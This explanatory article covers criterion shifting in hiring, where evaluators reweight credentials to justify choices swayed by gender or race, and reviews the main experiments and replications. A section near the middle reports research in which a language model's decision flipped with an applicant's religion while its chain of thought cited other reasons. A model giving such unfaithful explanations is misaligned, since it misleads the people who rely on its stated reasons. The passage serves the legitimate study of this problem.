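# Shifting Hiring Criteria to Justify Biased Choices

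## What does it mean to shift hiring criteria?

Criterion shifting happens when people choosing between job applicants decide which qualifications matter after they know whom they prefer. A choice partly based on gender or race then looks like a choice based on merit. For example, an official appointing a police chief might prefer a man. If the leading male applicant has a university degree but little experience on the street, the official calls education essential to the job. If the same man had spent his career on patrol and never finished college, the official would have called education secondary. Either view of the job is reasonable, but the official adopts one only after preferring the man.

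Credentials are what an applicant has, such as schooling, experience or skills. Hiring criteria are how much weight an evaluator gives each kind of credential for the job. Criterion shifting means changing those weights to suit the credentials of an applicant whom the evaluator prefers on other grounds. The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, who ran experiments with fictitious candidates for police chief, call the result "constructed criteria". Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, use an older word, casuistry, for justifying a choice influenced by group membership with reasons that sound acceptable. Participants in their studies did this by inflating the relative value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate held. Rationalization is the general term for explaining a decision with a reason that did not produce it.

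These terms don't imply that the evaluator is lying. An evaluator can sincerely believe that the job requires a degree, and Norton and colleagues argue that casuistry lets people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

### Where bias can enter a hiring decision

A simple model of hiring shows where the shift takes place. The evaluator gives each applicant a number for each credential, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

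score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the applicant's credentials, say street experience and education, each rated from 0 to 10. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the hiring criteria and add up to 1. Personnel managers actually use this calculation. A human resources textbook from eCampusOntario calls it the compensatory model of selection, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The textbook advises managers to work out the weights logically from their own experience, which leaves the weights to the judgment of the people who will also meet the applicants.

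Suppose applicant A has 9 for street experience and 4 for education, and applicant B has 4 and 9. With a weight of 0.6 on street experience and 0.4 on education, A scores 5.4 + 1.6 = 7.0 and B scores 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0. If the evaluator swaps the weights, A falls to 6.0, B rises to 7.0, and B gets the job, even though the evaluator has not misjudged any credential.

The evaluator can change the outcome without fully swapping the weights. The gap between A and B equals 5 × (w₁ − w₂), so A leads when street experience carries more than half of the weight and B leads when it carries less. Moving that weight from 0.51 to 0.49 changes who gets the job, and hardly anyone, perhaps not even the evaluator, would notice such a small change. But if B had 4 for street experience and 3 for education, A would be ahead on both and would win under any positive weights. Criterion shifting therefore works only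 when each applicant is better than the other at something.

Bias can also enter earlier, in how an evaluator perceives the credentials. Suppose the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, but an evaluator who favors B rates B's thin street record a 6 where a neutral reader would give it a 4. B now scores 7.2 and wins, although the hiring criteria haven't changed. The legal scholar Linda Hamilton Krieger argues in *The Content of Our Categories* (1995) that American judges tended to overlook this kind of bias. They treated discrimination as happening at the moment of decision, but sorting people by race, sex or national origin may already have distorted what an employer noticed and remembered. One of her clients, a Salvadoran man and the only nonwhite employee at a box factory, said that supervisors excused his coworkers' lapses and wrote up his own. If he was right, a manager who later weighed his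 personnel file fairly would still have reached a biased result, because the file was slanted.

Bias can enter last at the verdict. An evaluator may score A at 7.0 and B at 6.0 and hire B anyway, or set a lower passing mark for B. This is the crudest of the three routes and the easiest to catch where written scores exist, because the choice contradicts the evaluator's own scores. Misperception is harder to catch, but another reader can still check the file. Shifting the weights is convenient for an evaluator who wants to appear fair, because it requires neither an error about the file nor a choice that contradicts the scores.

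### Why one decision proves little

Proving a shift in a particular case requires showing that the evaluator would have weighted the credentials differently for another person, and the decision itself seldom shows that. Castilla and Ranganathan (2020), in *The Production of Merit*, point out that scholars in several fields have long found merit to be multifaceted and complex in practice. A police department can argue equally sensibly for a chief who knows the streets or for one who can run a budget, so an outsider who hears only one of these arguments has no grounds for calling it an excuse.

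In the box factory case, the manager denied that national origin had played any part. He cited lateness and safety violations, and said the worker was too easygoing to be a foreman. Time records could test the claim about lateness, and they showed that two Anglo employees had been late as often. The claim about temperament is harder to test. A foreman may need to be forceful, and the manager may always have thought so, but one promotion isn't enough to tell. Krieger writes that most such lawsuits turn into fights over whether the employer is lying, with one side insisting on a "real reason" and dismissing the stated one as "phony". Criterion shifting is hard to address in those terms, because an evaluator who has shifted the criteria may sincerely believe the justification.

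Several decisions by the same person can reveal more than a single decision. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022) describes a hypothetical hiring manager who repeatedly chooses between a man and a woman, each with either an MBA or a PhD. When the two have the same degree, the manager picks the woman. When their degrees differ, the manager picks the man, whichever degree he has. Any one of these choices has an innocent explanation, such as that one job calls for business training or another for research training. Together, though, the choices form a circle: the woman with the MBA beats the man with the MBA, who beats the woman with the PhD, who beats the man with the PhD, who beats the woman with the MBA. No fixed weights could produce these choices, because each winner would need a higher score than the next person in the circle, so the first woman would need a higher score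 than herself.

Mixed credentials matter here for the same reason as in the arithmetic above. A choice between a man and a woman with identical degrees is openly about gender. If their degrees also differ, the choice reveals less about the chooser's attitude to gender because there could be another reason for it. Cunningham and de Quidt call this mixing "dilution" and define an implicit preference as one whose influence grows as dilution increases. Their definition rests on behavior alone. The same choices could come from a manager who obeys a rule against passing over an equally qualified woman, cares about appearances, or unconsciously leans toward men, so the circle shows that gender affected the choices but not why.

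### What random assignment adds

Real managers rarely face four such neatly matched pairs, so experimenters create the comparison themselves. They write two versions of an application file, one strong on education and one strong on street experience, and put either a man's name or a woman's name on each. They randomly assign each evaluator one of the four combinations, then ask the evaluator how important education is for the job. The table gives invented average answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

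| Name on the file | Applicant has the education | Applicant lacks the education |
|---|---|---|
| Man's | 8 | 6 |
| Woman's | 7 | 7 |

Evaluators received their files at random, so the four groups should hold much the same views about policing on average. Yet they rate education two points more important when a male applicant has it than when he lacks it, and no more important when a female applicant has it. That difference between the two rows is the sign of criterion shifting by gender. A difference within one row would not be enough, because evaluators might give more weight to whatever strengths an applicant has, regardless of gender. In that case, both rows would read 8 and 6.

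The groups have to be large because evaluators differ widely. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of two points, which is typical for a scale of this kind. With ten evaluators in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of two points or more between the rows about one time in nine. With a hundred in each group, it would almost never do so. Even then, the experiment measures only averages. It can show that some evaluators shifted their criteria but not which ones, so it would be of little use to an applicant trying to prove a particular case.

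Researchers can learn evaluators' hiring criteria by asking what matters to them or by inferring the criteria from their judgments, a method psychologists call policy capturing. In policy capturing, the researcher collects an evaluator's ratings of many applicants and uses regression to find the weights on each credential that best reproduce the ratings. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight as the measure of importance. This weight is the expected change in the overall rating when one credential improves by one unit, and the paper argues that it stays the same whether or not the credentials tend to occur together. Criterion shifting would then appear as different weights for men and for women. The two methods can disagree because people can misreport what guides their judgments.

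Experiments like these usually take place in a laboratory or online, where nobody gets a job. An audit study tests real employers, who receive matched testers or fictitious résumés and do not know they are taking part. In *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, Gaddis (2017) describes the method as a field experiment that researchers use mainly where people would be tempted to give socially approved answers in surveys and interviews. An audit study normally records the employer's decision, such as an invitation to interview. Employers who send no invitation do not usually explain how they weighed the résumé, so a researcher looking for criterion shifting has to vary the credentials as well as the names and infer the weights from the pattern of replies.

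### What criterion shifting is not

Stereotyped perception, among other things, can look like criterion shifting. It occurs when a stereotype leads evaluators to misread a candidate's credentials. Experimenters can check for it by having evaluators rate both the quality of the credentials and their importance. If evaluators rate the woman's degree as highly as the man's but still treat degrees as less important when she is the one who has it, stereotyped perception cannot explain the result.

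Shifting hiring criteria is easily confused with using within-group standards, partly because psychologists call the latter "shifting standards". Using a within-group standard means judging a person against others of the same group, as in "good for a woman". People may call a woman who is five feet eleven very tall, but a man of the same height only tall. Similarly, an evaluator may describe a woman's work experience as "excellent" and a man's identical experience as "solid". The evaluator describes the same experience differently depending on the group, but still considers experience equally important for the job. Researchers can often tell the two apart by asking evaluators to answer in units that mean the same for everyone, such as years or dollars.

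Monica Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz found in 1997 that participants in a simulated evaluation of applicants required less proof of minimal competence from women and from Black applicants, but more proof of real ability. Within-group standards are sometimes appropriate. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of judging second graders and college students by different standards, but warns that people who want to be fair should try to avoid within-group standards in most work settings.

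Legitimate learning is the most awkward case because the hiring criteria really do change after the evaluator has met the applicants. A committee may advertise for an administrator, interview someone who speaks Spanish, and realize that half of the office's callers do too. If the committee has learned something about the job, it should give the same credit to every later applicant who speaks Spanish, and it should have been just as ready to learn this from a speaker of another race or gender. An outsider can seldom verify either condition in a single case. A randomized experiment can test the second, because evaluators who are only learning from the files should learn as much from a woman's file as from a man's. The most obvious remedy for biased shifts is prior commitment, in which evaluators state their hiring criteria before they learn who the applicant is, but if nobody may revise those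 criteria, the commitment also rules out changes based on legitimate learning.

### Reasons written by language models

Similar questions arise about language models, the AI systems that generate text and can screen résumés. Many of them write out a chain of thought, reasoning that precedes the answer, and readers may take it as the basis for the decision. Whether they should depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The official who finds education essential for one man and secondary for another gives explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case in a setting such as a courtroom,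 where a judge might rely on the explanation.

Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* cautions that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One common proxy is the counterfactual pair, two versions of one input that differ only in the feature under test. It serves the same purpose as random assignment but is more direct, because a researcher can run the model on each version separately, with no memory of the other. A person who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably realize what was being tested.

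*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) used such pairs to look for unverbalized bias, meaning features that systematically change a model's decisions but that its chain of thought rarely cites as a reason. In one pair of loan applications, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion turned a rejection into an approval. Neither chain of thought cited religion. In the rejection, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was a decisive obstacle, while in the approval, good credit outweighed the same ratio. The model appears to have changed the weights in the weighted sum. The pair shows that the sentence about religion changed the outcome, but not whether the new weighting produced the approval or only accompanied it.

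## Do evaluators redefine a job to suit an applicant's gender?

The main evidence that evaluators redefine jobs this way comes from *Constructed Criteria* (2005), in which Uhlmann and Cohen named the effect. In its first two experiments, 73 students rated an applicant for police chief and 112 rated an applicant for a professorship in women's studies. The students saw the same strengths and weaknesses in men and women, but they gave some credentials more weight when the applicant who had them was of the gender associated with the job. Fifteen years later, Uhlmann helped run a much larger replication of the police chief experiment. The effect did not appear, and male evaluators slightly favored women.

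### The police chief and the professor

Uhlmann and Cohen wrote profiles of two applicants for police chief. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues reused both profiles in their replication and published the wording in *Creative destruction in science* (2020). The streetwise applicant has spent 15 years on the town's police force, five of them on the homicide squad, has made many arrests and gets along well with other officers. But this applicant has only a two-year community college degree and little administrative experience, and sometimes offends important people. The educated applicant has a law degree and 20 years of experience running police departments in other towns, and is good with reporters and politicians. But this applicant has spent only three years on the street, has made few arrests and comes across as humorless.

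Neither applicant is better at everything, so evaluators can shift their criteria to favor either one. The profiles also differ in details that have little to do with schooling or street experience. The streetwise applicant is single and lives alone, while the educated one has a spouse and two teenagers. An evaluator who prefers one profile could be responding to any of these differences.

Each student read one randomly chosen profile with either a man's or a woman's name on it. The students rated how strong the applicant was in various areas and how important each area was for a police chief. Uhlmann and Cohen then combined the importance ratings into one index for streetwise credentials and another for educated credentials.

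The applicant's gender affected how students saw the job, not how they read the file. Stereotypes could have led them to rate the man as tougher or more streetwise than a woman with the same record, but they did not. Students considered educated credentials more important when a male applicant had them than when he lacked them, but a woman with the same education got no such benefit. The importance they gave to streetwise credentials did not depend on the applicant's gender. Perhaps this is because nearly everyone agrees that a police chief has to know the streets, while the value of a law degree is more debatable.

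The second experiment tested whether students simply preferred men for any job by using one that people associate with women, a women's studies professorship. The applicant was strong either in academic work or in political activism. This time the shift favored women, as students gave more weight to activism when a female applicant had been an activist. The weight they gave to academic credentials did not change. Together, the two experiments suggest that evaluators shift their criteria to favor whichever gender seems to fit the job.

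In both experiments, however, only one of the two indices moved. This is compatible with the theory, because changing a single weight can be enough to change who gets the job. But testing two indices also makes a false positive more likely. With two independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one will be significant by chance about 10 percent of the time. A significant shift in the predicted direction on at least one index in both experiments would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. That figure assumes that the researchers chose these tests in advance and didn't leave failed experiments unpublished. Psychologists seldom published their analysis plans beforehand in 2005, so readers can't easily check this.

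### A bias score for each evaluator

Uhlmann and Cohen also gave each student a score, which was the correlation between how strong the student rated the applicant in each area and how important the student rated that area. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a student treats the applicant's strengths as essential to the job and the applicant's weaknesses as unimportant.

Suppose an evaluator gives the educated applicant 9 for education, 8 for dealing with the media, 3 for knowing the streets and 2 for making arrests. If the evaluator then rates the importance of those areas as 8, 7, 6 and 5, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.96. Importance ratings of 7, 6, 6 and 7 would give a correlation of 0, and ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 would give −0.96.

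A high score doesn't prove that a particular evaluator shifted their criteria. In this example, someone who has always wanted educated police chiefs would score 0.96, but would score −0.96 if the applicant had the opposite strengths. Random assignment should roughly cancel out such fixed opinions, so they can't easily explain a higher average score for male applicants than for female ones.

Uhlmann and Cohen also used the scores to show that students who shifted the criteria in favor of men tended to consider themselves more objective. This gives reason to doubt that evaluators will notice and correct their own bias. The correlation has at least two possible explanations. Choosing convenient criteria may make people feel objective because they can point to a reason for their choice. Or people who already feel objective may trust their first impressions and look less critically at the reasons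 that support them.

### Making people feel objective

In a second paper, *"I think it, therefore it's true"* (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen tested whether feeling objective affects hiring by inducing that feeling in only some participants. Before evaluating an applicant, these participants rated how far they agreed with four statements, such as "My decisions are rational and objective." Hardly anyone disagrees with that, so most of them started on the application having just affirmed their own good judgment. The other participants answered neutral questions, such as whether they were morning people or enjoyed the radio.

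One of the experiments combined these questions with a puzzle in which participants made sentences out of scrambled words. For some participants, the puzzle contained words that evoke stereotypes of women, such as "pink," "gossiped," "Barbie" and "make-up." Psychologists call this priming, which means exposing people to an idea so that it comes to mind more easily afterward. Participants led to feel objective relied more on the stereotypes when judging applicants. In another experiment, the objectivity questions led men with strong stereotypical beliefs to rate male applicants above female ones.

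Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation was that people who feel objective treat their own thoughts as evidence. If someone who feels rational thinks a woman would struggle in the job, the thought seems to them more like a conclusion than a prejudice.

These results concern how favorably people rated the applicants and don't show that the evaluators changed the hiring criteria. A man who feels objective may trust his hunch that another man would do the job better without thinking about the criteria at all. So the 2007 experiments support the claim that a sense of objectivity can worsen discrimination, but they support criterion shifting only indirectly.

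A later experiment on age shows that people's stated criteria can change without their decisions changing. Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, combined a sense of objectivity with equity norms, meaning reminders to treat applicants fairly. Participants who thought of themselves as objective preferred the younger applicant with or without the reminders. But with the reminders, they rated expertise as more important to their decision and age as less important, so a firm that audited only their stated reasons would have wrongly concluded that the reminders worked.

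Here evaluators changed their criteria in response to a norm rather than a preferred applicant's credentials, so this isn't criterion shifting in the strict sense. But the experiment raises a problem for studies that rely on importance ratings, because those ratings may reflect how evaluators want to explain a choice rather than how they made it.

### Assertive women and social skills

Phelan, Moss-Racusin and Rudman avoided this problem in *Competent Yet Out in the Cold* (2008) by inferring the criteria from people's judgments. Their 428 participants evaluated men and women applying for a managerial job. Some applicants came across as assertive and ambitious, while others were more modest and warm. Participants rated each applicant's competence, social skills and suitability for the job. The researchers then checked whether ratings of competence or social skills better predicted ratings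 of suitability.

Competence was the better predictor for assertive men, modest men and modest women, but social skills were the better predictor for assertive women. Participants considered assertive women highly competent but less socially skilled than assertive men, so they gave more weight to the area where they had found these women lacking. An evaluator who does this can sincerely praise a woman's competence and still reject her.

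Unlike in Uhlmann and Cohen's study, perception and weighting both worked against the same applicants. Participants rated assertive women's social skills lower than assertive men's, and then gave those ratings more weight. The causation may also have run the other way. A participant who had already decided against an assertive woman could hardly call her incompetent after watching her excel, but could mark down her social skills, which are a matter of opinion. Ratings of social skills would then predict the hiring judgment because the judgment had produced them. The participant would be justifying a decision against her in both cases, but the hiring criteria would change only if the ratings were given more weight.

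### The 2020 replication

Tierney and colleagues repeated the police chief experiment on a larger scale to reduce the role of chance. They combined it with the objectivity questions and the word puzzle from the 2007 paper, and preregistered the study by recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They call it a semi-independent replication because Uhlmann, an original author, was on the team. His involvement made it hard to argue that the replicators had misunderstood the method, and he had no obvious reason to want the original finding to fail.

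The plan was to recruit 3,000 American adults through an online survey firm. After the word puzzle, participants went into one of four groups. One group answered the objectivity questions and another answered the neutral ones. Participants in the other two groups chose a value that mattered to them, such as creativity or a sense of humor. One of these groups wrote about a time they had lived up to the value, which psychologists call a self-affirmation, and the other wrote about a time they had failed to, which psychologists call a self-threat. If people discriminate partly to protect their self-image, the threat should make them discriminate more and the affirmation less.

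Participants then imagined that they had just become mayor of a town with a corrupt police department and soaring crime. They had won the election by promising a new police chief, and their reelection depended on choosing well. Each read about one applicant, Karen or Brian Rosno, who was either streetwise or educated. They rated the applicant in 11 areas, including toughness, computer skills and having kids, and then rated how important each area was for a police chief. Finally, they said how successful the applicant would be, how well the applicant would fit the job, and whether the town should hire the applicant.

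The researchers planned to analyze everyone's answers and then repeat the analysis without careless participants. These included people who misremembered the applicant's gender, gave the same number for every item on a scale, or finished so fast that they would have had to read 675 words a minute.

Unusually, they also tested four theories against each other, rather than only testing the original theory against no effect. Under the motivated discrimination theory, which was Uhlmann and Cohen's own, people prefer men for jobs like this and shift the criteria to justify that preference. Under the cognitive assimilation theory, stereotypes change how people see the applicant's credentials but not the criteria. Under the motivated liberalism theory, people with strong views about sexism now lean toward women. Under the study savviness theory, participants have learned to spot experiments on sexism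 and favor women to avoid looking sexist. The table shows the main predictions and the results.

| | Whom do decisions favor? | Perceived credentials | Hiring criteria | Effect of feeling objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated discrimination | Men | Same for both | Shift toward men | More bias against women |
| Cognitive assimilation | Men | Better for men | No shift | None |
| Motivated liberalism | Women | Same, or better for women | Shift toward women | More reliance on pro-women beliefs |
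| Study savviness | Women | Better for women | Shift toward women | None |
| Result | Women, among male evaluators only | No overall difference | No overall shift | Male evaluators rated women higher |

The original findings did not replicate. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria, which is the most important result for criterion shifting. It also had no overall effect on the perceived credentials, as in the original study. Men rated female applicants slightly higher than male ones, by 0.128 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a randomly chosen rating of Karen would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of Brian about 54 percent of the time. Women rated the two almost identically. Female evaluators showed some of the stereotype-based discrimination reported in the earlier papers, but this result did not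 hold up when the researchers analyzed the data in other ways.

In 2005, the students who thought themselves most objective shifted the criteria to favor men, but in the replication, participants who thought themselves highly objective chose criteria that favored women. Men who answered the objectivity questions also rated female applicants more favorably.

This reversal is compatible with some criterion shifting. The average effect can be zero if some evaluators favor men and others favor women, and at least one group in the replication adjusted the criteria to suit applicants of one gender. Perhaps people adjust the criteria to suit whomever they prefer, and that preference changed between the two studies. But nobody had predicted this from the original theory, under which people who feel objective should favor men. Because the replication tested many combinations of variables, this subgroup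 finding needs to be replicated before it can justify keeping the theory.

The replication also did not repeat the women's studies experiment or examine how much weight evaluators give to assertive women's social skills, so those findings still rest on the original studies.

### What other scientists expected

Tierney and colleagues had asked 194 independent scientists to forecast the replication's results, so they could check whether its failure was predictable. The forecasters estimated each of 24 effects, many of them interactions between several variables.

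The forecasters expected male evaluators to favor men by 0.357 standard deviations on average, which would mean that a rating of Brian beats a rating of Karen about 60 percent of the time. Male evaluators actually favored women, and the forecast was off by almost half a standard deviation. Of the 194 forecasters, 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. The forecasters came closer on female evaluators, predicting a preference for men of 0.110 standard deviations when the observed preference was 0.018.

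Individual forecasts were positively but weakly associated with the observed effects, with a coefficient of 0.027. When the researchers averaged the forecasts for each effect, the correlation with the results was 0.193, which could easily be chance with only 24 effects. The forecasters' beliefs about gender made no difference to their accuracy, so the error didn't come from one political camp.

The forecasts show how widely researchers expected men to discriminate against women in experiments like this, though not what people in general would do. The researchers had good reason to expect discrimination, since published studies had found it. If those studies exaggerated the effect, most of the field would have overestimated it too.

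### Why did the results change?

The simplest explanation is that the original samples were too small. The 73 students were spread over four versions of the application, so about 18 read each version. With groups that small, the gap between the shift for male applicants and the shift for female applicants has to reach about 0.93 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The threshold is about 0.75 with 112 students, and would be only about 0.14 with the 3,000 planned for the replication. If the ratings have a standard deviation of two points, as in the earlier example of four groups, those thresholds are 1.9, 1.5 and 0.3 points.

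This matters even if the effect is real. Suppose the true gap is 0.4 standard deviations, a substantial shift. An experiment with 73 students would detect it only about 13 percent of the time, and any statistically significant estimate would be more than twice the true size. A journal that prints only significant results would publish an exaggerated effect or nothing. So the first experiment provides weak evidence that evaluators shift criteria by gender, and almost no evidence of how large the shift is.

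Small samples could explain why an effect disappears in a larger study, but not why male evaluators would favor women.

Society may also have changed. Tierney and colleagues note that the original data were more than 15 years old, that stereotypes about women's competence have since shifted, and that the #MeToo movement may have made people more alert to the mistreatment of women. If so, Uhlmann and Cohen could have been right about students at the time. In the replication, participants who strongly rejected sexist beliefs tended to favor the female applicant, which fits this account. But the replication can't separate social change from a fluke in the original, because it also changed the participants, from students in the 2005 experiments to adults who take surveys online. Field experiments are better suited to tracking change because researchers have been sending applications to employers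 for decades. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2023) combined 44 years of these experiments in *On the trajectory of discrimination*.

Tierney and colleagues think their results fit study savviness best, followed by motivated liberalism. People who regularly take part in online studies have often seen a similar one before, so a participant who reads about a woman applying to run a police department may guess the study's purpose and overcompensate. The researchers measured savviness in four ways: how many studies participants had completed, whether they had done a similar one, whether they had taken a psychology course, and whether they suspected the study was about gender. In their main account of the results, they single out having done a similar study, which predicted favoring women.

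That evidence is suggestive at best. Participation in an earlier, similar study was not randomly assigned, and people who had done one may differ in other ways, such as age or politics. Participants also answered the question about earlier studies after evaluating the applicant, when the purpose of this one may have become clearer to them. Someone who had just thought hard about gender might be quicker to remember an earlier study as similar.

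The researchers also note that men, but not women, favored Karen, the female applicant. They cite research in which men are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist, but less likely to support feminism or #MeToo. The result therefore fits a fear of looking sexist better than feminist conviction, which should have led women to favor Karen more than men did.

Some of the study savviness theory's predictions also failed. If people favor women for the sake of appearances, feeling objective shouldn't matter, and neither should writing about a personal failure. Among men, both did. Men who felt objective rated women more favorably. Men who had written about failing to live up to a value they cared about were less inclined to favor women than men who had written about a success, but they didn't favor men. Only the essay result supported the original theory, since it suggests that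 protecting one's self-image plays a part. The participants were anonymous, so if they wanted to look good, it was probably to the researchers in general or to themselves.

To reconcile these findings, the researchers suggest that men have mixed motives. Men who know about this kind of research may favor women to avoid looking sexist. A blow to their self-esteem may then give them a reason to feel superior again, and the two tendencies cancel out. The researchers call this account highly speculative, which seems right, since they devised it after seeing the essay result it explains.

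The design of the replication may also have contributed. Half of the participants had just solved a puzzle containing words like "Barbie" and "make-up," which appeared in the 2007 paper but not in the original police chief experiment. Such words might well reveal the study's purpose to someone who then encounters a female police officer. A closer repetition of the 2005 experiment would include only participants who received both the neutral puzzle and the neutral questions. The design assigned one participant in eight to that group, which would be about 375 people in a sample of 3,000, roughly twice as many as in Uhlmann and Cohen's first two experiments together. Even a group of that size could reliably reveal only a fairly large shift, since the threshold for significance would be about 0.4 standard deviations.

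If familiarity with research reversed the results, participants who know less about research should behave more like the students of 2005. The replication plan allowed for this with a proposed second phase in partner laboratories, with college students and other adults. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* offers a partial comparison, repeating the 2007 experiment on stereotypical beliefs with male university students in Japan. The objectivity questions did not lead men with strong stereotypical beliefs to favor male applicants, and the study found no other significant effects. This gives no sign that the original pattern returns with student participants, though Japanese students may hold different stereotypes from American ones, and a lack of significant effects doesn't prove that there were none.

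## Does the same happen with race, admissions and direct choices between candidates?

Experiments on hiring, college admissions and jury selection suggest that it does. Participants favored one candidate partly because of gender or race, then cited whatever that candidate was good at as the reason. In most of these experiments, participants chose between two people, whereas in the police chief study, which failed to replicate, they rated only one. A direct choice shows clearly who loses out, but it makes the criteria harder to measure, because people tend to name the strengths of the candidate they picked, whatever their reason for the choice.

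### The construction foreman

Norton and colleagues ran six studies of casuistry. *Divided Minds, Divided Morals* (Payne and Cameron, 2015) describes the best known, which is about hiring a construction foreman, a job that people associate with men. Participants read a set of résumés in which two applicants stood out, one with more education than experience and the other with more experience than education. The researchers randomly varied which applicant was a man and which was a woman.

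Participants chose the man most of the time. They usually said they had based their choice on education, but when the better educated finalist was a woman, they cited experience instead. Advice for employers has since incorporated this result. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) lists casuistry among the biases that hiring committees should watch for, along with excessive reliance on elite schools.

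A hypothetical example shows how much we can learn from the reasons people give. Suppose 100 participants choose between an educated man and an experienced woman, and another 100 choose between an educated woman and an experienced man. In each group, 40 people choose the more educated candidate regardless of gender, 40 choose the more experienced one regardless of gender, and 20 choose the man whatever his credentials. Everyone then cites their chosen candidate's stronger credential as the reason.

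| | Educated man, experienced woman | Educated woman, experienced man |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the man | 60 | 60 |
| Cite education | 60 | 40 |
| Cite experience | 40 | 60 |

When the finalists swap genders, the number of people citing education falls by 20, which is the number who chose by gender. Nobody has mentioned gender, and no individual explanation looks odd. In the version with the educated man, 40 of the 60 people who cite education mean it, and the other 20 chose by gender but give the same answer in the same words. As with the importance ratings in the police chief study, the experiment can detect bias in a group without identifying who was biased.

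The 20 may also have reached their decision in different ways. Some may have engaged in criterion shifting, coming to believe that a foreman needs experience after seeing a man who had it. Others may have kept their criteria, still believing that education matters more, but picked the man anyway and then looked for something to say in his favor. Both kinds of participant would choose the same finalist and write down the same reason, so the foreman experiment doesn't show which of them shifted their criteria.

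Norton and colleagues interpret their results as criterion shifting, and a follow-up makes this interpretation more plausible. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that the justifications also arose naturally while participants were evaluating the candidates, not only as a strategy after they had chosen. A participant might, for example, already treat experience as important before making a choice.

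### When evaluators favor another group

Norton and colleagues designed their studies to test whether casuistry extends beyond cases like the foreman experiment, in which people used it to favor men for a traditionally male job. The studies covered race as well as gender and college admissions as well as employment. They also included cases in which participants had a motive to favor an out-group, meaning a group they didn't belong to.

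White participants who preferred a Black college applicant to a similarly qualified White one cited the applicant's academic record, much as people did when they preferred the White applicant. So a reason that shifts to suit the candidate shows only that group membership affected the choice and that the evaluator explained it some other way. It does not by itself show hostility toward a disadvantaged group.

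Fear of breaking the law can't easily explain why these participants avoided mentioning race. When the studies came out, American colleges could lawfully count race as one factor in admissions, a practice the Supreme Court largely ended in 2023. Someone who wanted a more diverse student body could have said so. But many people also want to appear colorblind, which conflicts with wanting diversity whenever a choice between a Black and a White applicant is close.

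People can ease this conflict by choosing candidates of different races across several decisions. In *Colorblindness and Diversity* (Norton, Vandello and colleagues, 2007), participants chose between candidates of different races several times. White participants who wanted to appear colorblind tended to select a racially diverse set, regardless of the candidates' specific qualifications.

A racially balanced set of choices can look fair while resting on contradictory criteria. Suppose a college has two places, and a Black and a White applicant compete for each one. In both pairs, the Black applicant has better grades and the White applicant has taken harder courses, by the same margins. An admissions officer who picks one Black and one White applicant has put grades first in one decision and courses first in the other. No fixed weighting of grades and courses could produce both choices unless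 it left the applicants in each pair exactly tied. Anyone who checked only the racial balance of the admitted class would find nothing wrong, and each rejected applicant would hear a sensible reason.

An employer who audits hiring by counting how many people from each group got jobs could make the same mistake, because the counts could balance even if race had decided individual cases.

### Why a mixed record leaves room for bias

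In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, participants' prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner had examined the same link in *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (2002), using college applicants whose records were strong, weak or mixed. A mixed record combined good high school grades with poor college entrance exam scores, or the reverse.

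Black applicants fared no worse than White ones when both parts of the record were strong or both were weak. When the record was mixed, participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice rated Black applicants lower. These participants also gave more weight to the weaker part of a Black applicant's record and to the stronger part of a White applicant's. Less prejudiced participants didn't show this discrimination against Black applicants.

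The record had to be mixed because changing the weights changes the total only when an applicant's grades and exam scores differ. An applicant with 9 out of 10 for both has a weighted sum of 9 under any weights that add up to 1, and an applicant with 3 for both always gets a 3. But if the applicant has a 9 and a 3, the total depends heavily on the weights. An evaluator who puts 0.7 on the stronger part arrives at 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2, while one who puts 0.7 on the weaker part arrives at 2.7 + 2.1 = 4.8. A White applicant scored the first way and a Black applicant scored the second way would end up 2.4 points apart with identical records.

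The same three researchers prefer another explanation. *On the Nature of Contemporary Prejudice* (Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues, 2008) sets out a theory of aversive racism, which concerns White Americans who sincerely believe in equality and consider themselves unprejudiced, but who also have negative feelings about Black people, often without being aware of them. According to the theory, such people don't discriminate when the right decision is obvious, because doing so would damage their self-image. They discriminate when the right decision is unclear or when they can attribute it to something other than race. For example, a college would clearly admit a student with excellent grades and scores and reject one with neither, but it could defend either decision about a student with a mixed record.

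Both explanations fit the admissions results. An applicant who was middling on both parts, with a 6 for grades and a 6 for exam scores, would help to separate them. The right decision on this applicant is unclear, so aversive racism predicts discrimination. But the weighted average would be 6 whatever weights evaluators chose. If they still marked down the Black applicant, they must have done it by some means other than shifting the criteria.

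People can use an excuse to discriminate even when there are no credentials to weigh. In an experiment that Gaertner and Dovidio published in 1977, White participants witnessed an emergency. When they thought they were the only witness, more than 85 percent helped, whether the victim was Black or White. When they thought others had seen it too, 75 percent helped a White victim and only 37.5 percent helped a Black one. Believing that there were other witnesses gave them a reason not to help that was unrelated to race. Criterion shifting may be the form this more general behavior takes when people weigh qualifications.

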